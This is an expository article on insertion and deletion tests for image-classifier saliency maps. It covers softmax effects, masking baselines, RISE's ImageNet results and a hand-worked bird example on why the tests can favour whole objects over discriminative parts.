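# Insertion and deletion tests for saliency maps, and why they can favour whole objects over discriminative parts

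## Saliency maps, faithfulness and discriminative parts

A saliency map gives every pixel of an image a score for how much that pixel mattered to a classifier's output. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the image. Saliency maps are sometimes called attribution maps, and a procedure for making one is an attribution method. Dozens of these methods exist, and their results differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

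Saliency maps have no ground truth to check them against, so researchers use indirect tests. The most common are insertion and deletion, which reveal or mask pixels in the order the map ranks them and track the classifier's confidence. These tests may favour a map that covers a whole animal over one that highlights only the few details that distinguish its species.

### From pixels to probabilities

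An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and puts out one number for each class on its list. In a convolutional network, the kind that most research on saliency maps has studied, successive layers turn the image into feature maps, coarse grids that record how strongly some learned pattern appears at each place. In many of these networks the last layer averages each feature map and adds up the averages, with a separate set of weights for every class. The result for a class is its logit, a score with no upper or lower limit. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ into probabilities that add up to one:

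$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{i} e^{z_i}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the classes, so the probability of "cow" moves whenever the logit of "horse" or "tractor" moves. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, draw out what follows. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability at all. And the effect of a small change in a pixel $x$ on the probability of class $c$ comes to

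$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_i p_i \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

which is the pixel's effect on the logit of $c$, minus its average effect on all the logits, with each class weighted by its current probability. A pixel that lifts every logit equally may look very important to the logit of $c$ and has no influence whatever on the probability.

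The choice between explaining the logit and the probability therefore matters. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) chose the logit when they generated images to typify a class, because an optimiser can raise a probability just by lowering the other classes' logits. They also tried the probability, but the images were less clear.

### Where the maps come from

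Four kinds of attribution method recur in the experiments on insertion and deletion. Gradient methods, one of the four, compute how fast the class score changes with each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues did this with a single backward pass and kept the largest absolute gradient across each pixel's colour channels.

Class activation maps combine feature maps from deep inside the network. Grad-CAM, the best known method, weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class logit with respect to it, adds the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the coarse result to the size of the image. It normally starts from the last convolutional layer, so it explains only a fraction of the network, as Rao, Böhle and Schiele observe in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*.

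RISE does not need access to the network's internals. It repeatedly hides random parts of the image and records the class probability each time. A pixel's score is, in effect, the average probability over the trials that left it visible. The paper that proposed RISE also proposed the insertion and deletion tests.

Optimised masks are found by search. Fong and Vedaldi's method searches for a mask that lowers the class score as much as possible, with penalties for size and roughness. A later variant fixes the mask's area in advance.

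### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise cows by grass, because nearly every cow in its training photographs stood in a pasture. A faithful saliency map of this classifier highlights the grass rather than the cow. The map is right about the classifier, which learned the wrong feature, but most people would call the map wrong. It would also score poorly on a common measure of map quality, overlap with a box around the cow.

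Faithfulness is how well a saliency map reflects what the model used, regardless of what a person would have looked at. Plausibility is how well the map agrees with people or with object boxes. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), which uses the term "correctness" for faithfulness, warns against confusing the two. An odd-looking map can come from a flawed model or a flawed attribution method, and inspecting the map can't show which. Of the 312 papers it reviewed that introduced explanation methods, one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that look sensible.

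The cow is a thought experiment, but Rao and colleagues note that real networks are known to use context outside an object's box. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, show a bird photograph where the map for the top class puts heavy weight on a few spots of background, and they suspect that the network used them. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, describes a tiger shark that a network mistook for a hammerhead. The map marks the shark's tail, whereas maps of correctly classified sharks mark the body. These readings are useful for finding faults in a model, but they assume that the map is faithful.

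### What stands in for a missing pixel

The natural way to check whether a region mattered is to run the classifier without it. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) explain in *Explaining by Removing* that this is difficult because most models take a fixed list of inputs and can't compute an output if one is missing. The missing input has to be replaced with something, called the baseline. RISE sets hidden pixels to zero. LIME, another masking method, can make them grey, Fong and Vedaldi blur them, and FIDO-CA uses a generative model to fill them in to fit the surroundings.

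No baseline is neutral. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring fails to remove large, smooth things such as mountains. Black pixels are a feature of many images, so blacking out a crow removes less than blacking out a swan. Sarpong and Commey use a two-input toy model, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, to show that the baseline can change the correct answer. They explain the output at $(1,1)$ with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Each input receives half the credit when the baseline is $(0,0)$, but the second input receives all of it when the baseline is $(1,0)$. Both results are correct because they describe different changes.

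If the training set is ordinary, a photograph with a black hole where a wing should be is also out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images the model learned from. The model's output may therefore reflect the strangeness of the image rather than the missing wing. The toy model has the same problem. If the two inputs were always equal in the training data, the point $(1,0)$ never occurred there, so the data did not constrain the model's output at that point. How unfamiliar a masked image is depends on the network's training. Simonyan and colleagues, for instance, blanked out random parts of their training images to add variety, so their network had already been trained on images with holes.

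### Two blue birds

The Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala are both blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran Grad-CAM on a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak, once for the correct species and once for the Grandala, and got nearly identical maps, both centred on the body. At the last layer, Grad-CAM's weight for each feature map is, up to a constant, the classifier's weight for the class, so classes with similar weights get similar maps.

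The Blue Grosbeak is the target class, whose score is being explained, and the Grandala is a rival class, with which the target could be confused. The blue body is a shared part because it raises the scores of both classes. The wing is a discriminative part because it raises the target's score more than the rival's. Both terms describe effects on a particular classifier's scores, which may not match the features a field guide uses to tell the birds apart. Both also depend on the rival. If the rival were another bird with the same wings, the grosbeak's discriminative part would have to be elsewhere.

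An invented example shows how the two kinds of part affect a probability. A classifier of 200 species gives the photograph a logit of 10 for Blue Grosbeak, 9 for Grandala and 0 for each of the other 198. Softmax then gives the grosbeak a probability of 73%.

| What goes missing | Grosbeak logit | Grandala logit | Grosbeak probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 9 | 73% |
| The wing, worth 2 to the grosbeak only | 8 | 9 | 26% |
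| A patch of body, worth 2 to both | 8 | 7 | 70% |
| The whole body, worth 6 to both | 4 | 3 | 20% |

For the same loss of logit, the wing matters far more than the body. But the body is large, and removing all of it lowers the grosbeak's probability more than removing the wing does. The grosbeak's lead over the Grandala has not changed, but most of the probability is now on the 198 other species. A shared part can therefore be strong evidence for the target class without helping to distinguish it from its nearest rival.

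### "Why this class?" and "why not that one?"

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the question "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?" An answer to the second is a contrastive explanation. In the paper's example, a network classifies a bird as a spoonbill. For "Why spoonbill?", Grad-CAM highlights the body, with its shape and colour. For "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", the paper's own method highlights the neck, because a flamingo's is longer and S-shaped. The two maps of this prediction differ, but both can be faithful.

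Contrastive maps often differ little from plain saliency maps. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, Prabhushankar and colleagues computed a contrastive map against each of the other 999 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Against most classes, such as golf ball or minibus, the map marks the dog's face, as plain Grad-CAM does. It narrows to the snout only against the boxer, a similar breed. The two kinds of map differ more when a class has close rivals, which is why studies in this area often use images of birds.

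The choice between logit and probability bears on which question a map answers. Cai proves that a Grad-CAM map computed from the probability is a weighted sum of differences between maps computed from the logits. With $E_k$ for the logit map of class $k$, before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero,

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \,(E_c - E_k)$$

The formula weights each rival by its probability. In the invented example, the Grandala has almost all of the probability not assigned to the grosbeak, so the sum is very nearly the grosbeak's map minus the Grandala's, and the blue body cancels out. When the model gives one class a probability very close to 1, the rivals' probabilities are all close to zero and the map fades away. This happened to Cai with a picture of an axolotl, which the network classified correctly with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$.

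Eriksson and colleagues saw the same contrast in real photographs when they repeated experiments that Wang and Wang had published in 2022. They used a network tuned on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, and kept only images where the runner-up species had a probability above 10%. The logit maps for the top two species looked much alike, while the probability maps were almost complementary. The team then kept the regions that a Grad-CAM map marked as positive for the top species, blurred the rest, and measured how the top two species divided the probability between them. The top species' share rose from 0.712 to 0.747 with the logit map and to 0.858 with the probability map. This is decent evidence that the probability map finds what separates the two species. It does not make the logit map unfaithful, because the two-way share tests only how well a map answers the contrastive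 question of why the network favours one species over the other.

The insertion and deletion tests are hard to place between these two questions. Both track only the target class's probability, and Zhang and colleagues object that most measures of faithfulness do this and so overlook similar classes. The objection is only partly right, because the other classes affect that probability through the softmax denominator. A map of the wing and a map of the whole bird may each be a faithful answer to a different question, but the tests will still rank one above the other. The softmax formula alone doesn't determine which ranks higher. In the invented example, the wing has more effect per unit of logit, but the body has more in total. The remaining questions are when the map of the whole bird scores higher, and whether that is because of the evidence the classifier used or because of how the classifier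 reacts to half-masked images.

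## The original insertion and deletion tests

The two tests grew out of an experiment on handwritten digits. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed an attribution method that passes the class score back through the network, layer by layer, and divides it among the pixels. To test whether the high-scoring pixels affected the network's prediction, they changed those pixels and observed the result.

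### Flipping the pixels of a digit

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection in which nearly every pixel is close to black or white. Bach and colleagues flipped pixels from black to white or white to black in 1,011 threes and 983 fours. The network's score for the correct digit fell sharply when they started with the highest-scoring pixels, and very slowly when they started with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero.

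Some of the high-scoring pixels were blank. The empty space to the left of a three matters because ink there would make it an eight, and flipping the high-scoring blank pixels did make the network classify threes as eights. Bach and colleagues chose not to grade maps by their overlap with the digit because a map of the pen strokes alone would have left this evidence out.

Flipping works less well for photographs, because most of their pixels have no obvious opposite. Bach and colleagues suggested that each category might need its own mask. For example, a grey box hides a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

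### Removing regions in order

Much the same team moved on to photographs in the same year. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by the saliency map and filled them with random colours one after another. They called this order "most relevant first". They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, and scored each attribution method by the area over the perturbation curve:

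$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the last step, $f$ is the class score, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. A good map makes the score fall early, so a larger area is better. On 5,040 images from each of three collections, layer-wise relevance propagation beat both competing methods. On one collection, plain gradient maps did worse than a random order.

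An appendix adds the opposite order, "least relevant first". With a good map, the class score should then stay high for a long time. The gap between the two curves measures how well the map separates important regions from unimportant ones. Samek and colleagues used this gap to compare ways of removing a region. Blurring failed to remove the information, a constant colour did only moderately well, and random colours worked best.

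One illustration in the paper shows a map that covers every stroke of a handwritten three. Samek and colleagues call this map "not useful for explaining classification decisions", because the strokes alone do not distinguish a three from an eight or a nine. They based this judgement on the illustration, not on a perturbation score. Still, at least some of the people who devised these tests thought a map of the whole object was a poor explanation.

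### The deletion game

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, turned removal into a search problem. Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the target probability collapse. Let $m$ be a mask with the value 1 where the image stays intact and 0 where it disappears, and let $\Phi(x;m)$ be the masked image. The game is to find

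$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

The first term charges for every pixel removed and the second is the remaining probability of the target class $c$. A "preservation game" reverses the goal and looks for the smallest region that keeps the probability high by itself:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

Fong and Vedaldi used the idea behind these formulas to compare methods as well as to produce maps. They drew boxes around the strongest parts of each method's map, blurred the contents and recorded the smallest box that suppressed the target probability by 80, 90, 95 or 99%. On average their own masks needed the smallest boxes. This procedure is already close to a deletion test, except that it reduces each map to a rectangle.

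### Petsiuk's objection to object boxes

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gave the tests their present form and the names "deletion" and "insertion". At the time, researchers often graded saliency maps by whether they fell inside a box that a person had drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that this measures agreement with people. A classifier might, for example, recognise a car partly by the road under it, which lies outside the box. Drawing the boxes also takes a lot of work.

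In a follow-up, *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) reported real cases of detectors using ski poles to find skis and the tap to find a sink. They also trained a detector on images with a coloured dot at one corner of every box around a fire hydrant. When they moved the dot elsewhere, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was only background, and the saliency map correctly marked the dot.

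This is a strong argument against using boxes to measure faithfulness, but it does not yet support masking. Petsiuk and colleagues describe their tests as free from human bias, but a person still has to choose the baseline and the number of pixels to change at each step.

### The two procedures

Both tests need an image, a classifier, a target class and a saliency map. They change $N$ pixels at a time because a typical 224 by 224 input has 50,176 pixels, and changing them one by one would mean running the network about that many times for each map.

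Deletion works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest saliency to the lowest.
2. Run the classifier on the intact image and record the target probability, $h_0$.
3. Set the next $N$ pixels in the ranking to zero.
4. Run the classifier again and record the new probability.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every pixel is zero.
6. Compute the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed.

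Insertion uses the same ranking in the other direction of travel, from an empty picture to a full one:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest saliency to the lowest.
2. Blur the whole image heavily, run the classifier on it and record the target probability, $h_0$.
3. Restore the next $N$ pixels to their original values.
4. Run the classifier again and record the new probability.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the original image is back.
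6. Compute the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels restored.

After $n$ steps there are $n+1$ recorded probabilities. The trapezoid rule, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) specifies in its formal restatement of insertion, gives the area as

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{h_{k-1}+h_k}{2}$$

The result is the average height of the curve and lies between 0 and 1. A deletion score of 0.10 means the target probability averaged about 10% over the whole removal. Lower scores are better for deletion and higher scores for insertion.

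The tests use only the order in which a saliency map ranks the pixels, as Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn to Rank*. Squaring every score in a map of positive values would change its appearance a great deal without changing its test results. So a map with one sharp peak gets the same results as a nearly flat map that ranks the pixels identically.

The quantity on the vertical axis also affects the result. Samek and colleagues tracked the logit, the output of the last linear layer, when they compared ways of removing regions, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues track the probability. In the earlier Blue Grosbeak example, a test that tracks logits would score the wing and the patch of body equally, although the wing affects the probability far more.

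### A constant for deletion, a blur for insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues considered using the same baseline for both tests but decided against it. They worried that inserting pixels onto a plain canvas could create false evidence. For example, if the first pixels form an oval, the classifier may label it a balloon. A blurred canvas makes this less likely, because the revealed region has no sharp edge against its surroundings and the blur has already removed most of the fine detail. They also report that the blurred canvas gave higher scores for all methods.

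The deletion test was meant to make the prediction fail as quickly as possible. Blurring a small region doesn't do this, because a good classifier can fill in the detail from the surroundings and from the coarse information that survives the blur, so the test sets deleted pixels to a constant instead. This constant can be mid-grey rather than black, because many networks take images from which the average colour has been subtracted, which makes zero a mid-grey. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019), which used the RISE code, describes its deleted pixels as mid-grey.

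The evidence available in 2018 was mixed. Samek and colleagues had found blur too weak to remove information, which supports the choice for deletion. Fong and Vedaldi had found that constant colours and noise produce artefacts more easily than blur because they create sharp colour contrasts, which counts against that choice. In one of their examples, a mask meant to delete a pole instead put sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky. Higher insertion scores for every method do not make the blurred canvas more accurate. The choice of baseline can change which method ranks first.

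### Random masks and the ImageNet results

The same paper introduced the random-masking method RISE. To make a mask, the method switches each cell of a 7 by 7 grid on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image and crops it at a random offset. The saliency of a pixel $\lambda$ is then

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

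where $I \odot M_i$ is the image under mask $M_i$, $N$ is now the number of masks and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value. Masking every pixel independently would need far more samples, and tiny scattered changes can disturb a network out of proportion to their content. The coarse grid avoids both problems and makes the maps smooth. Each cell is about 32 pixels wide in the finished mask.

Petsiuk and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet's validation images with two networks, using 8,000 masks per image for ResNet50 and 4,000 for VGG16. "Sliding window" is an older method that covers one square of the image at a time.

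| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

RISE came first in every column. But RISE builds its maps by masking images and recording the target probability, which is also how the tests score maps. RISE and the deletion test both set the hidden pixels to zero. Some of RISE's lead may therefore come from its similarity to the tests.

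The table weakens this suspicion, because the sliding window is also a masking method and it came last in every column. One difference is that the window hides 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the image, whereas a RISE mask hides around half. Insertion and deletion also use many half-hidden images, so RISE samples conditions closer to those of the tests. The shared zero cannot fully explain RISE's results either, because its lead over Grad-CAM on ResNet50 is larger on insertion (0.050), which uses a blur, than on deletion (0.016).

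Insertion scores are better for ResNet50, the more accurate network, but all four methods have lower, and so better, deletion scores on VGG16. Petsiuk and colleagues' remark that the values are better for ResNet50 is therefore true only of insertion. A network whose confidence drops easily will produce low curves in both tests whatever map it gets, so the scores can be used to rank maps of one network but not to tell which of two networks has the better maps.

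### Deletion as insertion in reverse

With the same baseline for both tests, the deletion score of a map equals the insertion score of the same map with its ranking reversed. The proof needs only a look at which pixels are visible. Suppose deletion takes $n$ equal steps. After $k$ of them, the top $k$ batches have gone and the bottom $n-k$ batches remain. Now reverse the map $A$ by changing the sign of every score, and run insertion on $-A$. After $n-k$ steps it has revealed the bottom $n-k$ batches of the original ranking, and everything else is baseline. The classifier receives exactly the same picture, so

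$$h^{\text{del}}_k(A) = h^{\text{ins}}_{n-k}(-A)$$

for every $k$. One curve is the mirror image of the other, and the areas are equal:

$$\text{Del}(A) = \text{Ins}(-A)$$

The identity is exact with the trapezoid rule. Schinagl and colleagues use one reference image for both tests but average only $h_1$ to $h_n$, without the starting value, so the two areas differ by the probability of the intact image minus that of the baseline, divided by $n$. This difference is negligible when $n$ is large.

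A random ranking therefore has the same expected score on both tests, because it is still random when reversed. Its expected difference between insertion and deletion scores is zero, which gives a natural baseline for other rankings. If removal continues to the end of the image, this difference also equals the gap that Samek and colleagues measured between their two orders of removal, apart from details of the averaging.

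Despite the identity, the two tests measure different things. Insertion depends on how few of the top-ranked pixels are enough to produce the prediction, and deletion on how many of the bottom-ranked pixels can be present without producing it. The tests become redundant only under another definition of deletion. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, remove the lowest-ranked pixels first and measure how much the output changes. With a single baseline, their deletion area is exactly 1 minus their insertion area. They note that researchers typically use two baselines, and they do so themselves.

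Petsiuk and colleagues use a different baseline for each test, so the identity does not connect their two scores. But it does show that their deletion test is the same as inserting the reversed map onto a constant canvas, the baseline they rejected for insertion because the inserted pixels could be classified as a balloon. Late in a deletion run, the remaining pixels are islands on a plain background, and their outline can carry information of its own. If that outline leads the classifier to predict "balloon", the probability of "goldfish" falls and the map's deletion score improves.

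### Sufficient pixels and indispensable pixels

Insertion measures whether the top-ranked pixels are sufficient for the prediction, and deletion measures whether the prediction holds without them. A map can do well on insertion but worse on deletion when an image contains the same evidence twice. For example, a photograph might show two goldfish, either of which is enough for the classifier. A map that ranks all of one fish first does well on insertion because one fish restores the prediction. It does worse on deletion because the probability stays high until the ranking reaches the second fish. A map that ranks the most discriminative parts of both fish first could do better on deletion.

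*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) compares masks from the deletion and preservation games and observes that fewer pixels have to be removed to delete the evidence for a class than have to be kept to preserve it. This gives some reason to expect small discriminative parts to do better on deletion than on insertion.

Two results fit that expectation. The 2019 paper on the perceptual ball reports that blurring a saliency map, which spreads its high scores over neighbouring pixels, improved the insertion score and worsened the deletion score. In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar split when they explained CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They tracked accuracy over 50,000 ImageNet images instead of the target probability. CLIPSurgery, an earlier method that gives nearly the same high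 score to the whole target region, matched their method on insertion (0.383 against 0.384) but did much worse on deletion (0.312 against 0.246). Zhao and colleagues explain that a nearly uniform map can't rank the most important pixels first.

Neither result establishes why insertion favours broad maps more than deletion does. In the original protocol, the two tests differ in both direction and baseline, and a smooth, connected region may look more natural on a blurred background. An experimenter would have to hold the baseline fixed to separate its effect from that of direction.

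### The tests in current use

Both tests remain standard. Schinagl and colleagues call them widely used, and Møller and colleagues write that researchers often assess faithfulness with these curves. Both teams also train models to produce maps that score well on the tests. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) drops two other popular measures, average drop and average increase, because of a known flaw. It keeps insertion and deletion because they do not treat object annotations as a substitute for the model's evidence, but calls them imperfect because the inputs they create are unlike any the model has seen.

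Researchers have also applied the tests beyond image classifiers. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues adapted them to object detectors in 2020 by tracking how closely the detector's output matches the original detection. Zhao and colleagues delete and insert caption words as well as image pixels. *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies both tests to a vision-language model and tracks the likelihood the model assigns to its own text response after changes to 5, 15 and 30% of the pixels.

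The protocol now has several variants. *Saliency-R1* inserts pixels onto a blank canvas, while *FRInGe* (2026) uses one blurred image for both tests, so the reversal identity holds. Zhao and colleagues stop after half of the image. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), "deletion" removes the least relevant pixels first and a higher score is better, so the result is an insertion curve read backwards and cut off at 90% removal. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that results also depend on the size of the regions removed and on whether the curve tracks the predicted class or the correct one. Deletion scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even for the same method and network.

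## A ten-patch bird worked by hand

We can invent a classifier whose output depends only on the visible evidence, not on how unusual a half-masked image looks. If the tests still favour whole objects on this classifier, the bias must come from the evidence.

The invented picture has one wing patch, three body patches and six background patches. Each visible body patch adds 2 to the logits of both the target class and the rival class. The wing patch, when visible, adds 2 to the target's logit only. Background patches and hidden patches add nothing. All other classes together count as one class with a fixed logit of 4.

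Let $b$ be the number of body patches in view, and let $w$ be 1 if the wing is in view and 0 if not. The target probability is then

$$p = \frac{e^{2b+2w}}{e^{2b+2w}+e^{2b}+e^{4}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2w}+e^{4-2b-2w}}$$

In the last denominator, $e^{-2w}$ is the term for the rival and $e^{4-2b-2w}$ is the term for all the other classes. The wing shrinks both terms by a factor of about 7.4, while a body patch shrinks only the other classes' term, by the same factor.

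| Body patches in view | Target probability without the wing | Target probability with the wing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.117 |
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.468 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.787 |
| 3 | 0.468 | 0.867 |

Without the wing, the target's probability can never exceed one half, because the rival always has the same logit. But the wing alone brings it to only 12%, because the other classes still hold most of the probability.

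### Three rankings

Ranking A puts the wing first, then the body, then the background. Ranking B puts the body first, then the wing, then the background. Ranking C puts the wing first, then the background, then the body.

Ranking C represents a map that gives credit only to the discriminative part. The body and background all score zero, and C shows the worst order the software could produce when breaking those ties. Contrastive maps can come close to such a map because shared parts cancel out.

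| Patches changed | Insertion, A | Insertion, B | Insertion, C | Deletion, A | Deletion, B | Deletion, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| 1 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.117 | 0.468 | 0.787 | 0.468 |
| 2 | 0.468 | 0.333 | 0.117 | 0.333 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| 3 | 0.787 | 0.468 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.117 | 0.468 |
| 4 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.468 |
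| 5 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.468 |
| 6 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.468 |
| 7 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.468 |
| 8 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.468 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.333 |
| 9 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.787 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| **Score** | **0.70** | **0.66** | **0.25** | **0.15** | **0.19** | **0.42** |

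The scores come from the trapezoid rule. For insertion with ranking A, for example, the sum is

$$\frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{0.018}{2}+0.117+0.468+0.787+6\times 0.867+\frac{0.867}{2}\right)\approx 0.70$$

Ranking A is the best on both tests, and no other order of the ten patches gives a better value at any step. Putting the discriminative part first therefore does not worsen a map's score. Ranking C starts with the same patch as A but scores far worse. A random order would average 0.42 on each test, so C does worse than chance on insertion and no better than chance on deletion.

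The tests penalize C for not ranking the shared parts above the background. Like the grosbeak's blue body, these parts raise the target relative to all the other classes. Until the body appears, the wing barely changes the target's probability.

C's bad scores are fair if the map is meant to explain why the model chose this bird, but not if it is meant to explain why the model chose this bird rather than its rival, since the body is then as irrelevant as the background. Zhang and colleagues proposed a measure for similar classes called relative drop. It masks the top-ranked pixels, then subtracts the fall in the rival's probability from the fall in the target's. Masking the wing, which both A and C rank first, lowers the target's probability from 0.867 to 0.468 and raises the rival's from 0.117 to 0.468, so the relative drop is about 0.75 for both maps. It is about 0.07 for B, which loses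 a body patch instead.

Something like the missing wing occurs in real photographs. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) masked the pixels that a ResNet50 needed to label a picture as a colobus monkey. The network then labelled the rest of the picture a guenon, another monkey. Kelly and Chockler suggest that it had relied on the muzzle for the colobus label. They report only a few cases on ImageNet where the new label was so close to the old one.

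### Ties

A map that scores the wing above zero and the other nine patches at exactly zero leaves those nine tied, and the software has to put them in some order. The best order produces ranking A and the worst produces ranking C, so the same map's insertion score can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.70.

Random tie-breaking spreads the three body patches evenly, on average, among the six background patches. This gives an expected insertion score of 0.52 and an expected deletion score of 0.27, both much better than C's scores but worse than B's 0.66 and 0.19. So in this example, a map of the wing alone scores worse than a map that ranks the whole body ahead of the wing, even without an unlucky tie order.

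Exact ties are common in maps that set negative values to zero, as Grad-CAM does. If a program breaks ties by position, from the top of the image down, its results will depend on where the bird is in the frame. But real maps are usually smooth, so a high score on the wing spills over onto the pixels around it. If those pixels belong to the body, some of the shared evidence moves up the ranking by accident.

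In this example, covering a larger area does not by itself improve a map's scores. A map that ranked background patches among the body patches would cover more of the picture but score worse. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) make a different claim in *Disentangling Where and When*, that insertion inherently favours larger masks.

### How much the wing has to be worth

Ranking A beats B by 0.046 on both insertion and deletion. The gaps are equal because the body patches are interchangeable, so deleting patches in A's order leaves the same evidence that inserting patches in B's order reveals. The two tests therefore always agree about A and B in this example, however much evidence the wing provides.

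Both results reverse, though, if the wing adds 1 to the target's logit instead of 2. B then moves ahead, with an insertion score of 0.550 against 0.546 and a deletion score of 0.133 against 0.138. The break-even point comes when the wing adds about 1.1, a little over half of what a body patch adds. Below that value, both tests favour a map that ranks the shared parts first, although the wing is still the only thing that separates the two birds. The margins near the break-even point are tiny compared with the penalty for ranking C.

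With the wing worth 1, the two tests also favour different first patches. A body patch is better to insert first, because it raises the probability to 0.107, while the wing raises it only to 0.047. The wing is better to delete first, because removing it lowers the probability from 0.705 to 0.468, while removing a body patch lowers it only to 0.576.

This is because the target competes with different classes at the two ends. In the original version of the example, the other classes have 96% of the probability when nothing is in view. When the whole picture is in view, they have less than 2% and the rival has 12%. Any evidence for a blue bird therefore helps at the start of an insertion run, when the target is competing with every other class. At the start of a deletion run the main competitor is the rival, so the wing matters most. This is one reason, apart from the baseline, to expect a preference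 for shared parts to be stronger at the start of insertion than at the start of deletion.

### When the preference disappears

The penalty for ranking C depends on what the target competes with, what the curve tracks and how far the curve runs. Each table cell gives the insertion score followed by the deletion score.

| Version of the test | A: wing, body, background | B: body, wing, background | C: wing, background, body |
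|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, all classes compete | 0.70, 0.15 | 0.66, 0.19 | 0.25, 0.42 |
| Probability, only the rival competes | 0.86, 0.52 | 0.75, 0.63 | 0.86, 0.52 |
| Target logit minus rival logit | 1.9, 0.1 | 1.3, 0.7 | 1.9, 0.1 |
| Target logit alone | 6.4, 1.6 | 6.4, 1.6 | 2.8, 5.2 |
| Probability, first three patches only | 0.33, 0.43 | 0.23, 0.58 | 0.10, 0.53 |

If the rival is the only competing class, the term for the other classes drops out of the formula and the body has no effect on the probability. Rankings A and C then tie, and B does worse. A classifier for many bird species does not necessarily meet this condition, because a blue body separates two blue species from all the brown ones. The body remains useful evidence unless every class shares it.

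Tracking the target's logit minus the rival's has the same effect, because each body patch adds equally to both, but the rival has to stay the same throughout the run. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a margin that subtracts the highest competing logit, whichever class it belongs to. If the fixed logit of 4 in the example belonged to a single class, removing two body patches would cut this margin from 2 to 0, because that class would overtake the rival. The body patches would then affect the score again.

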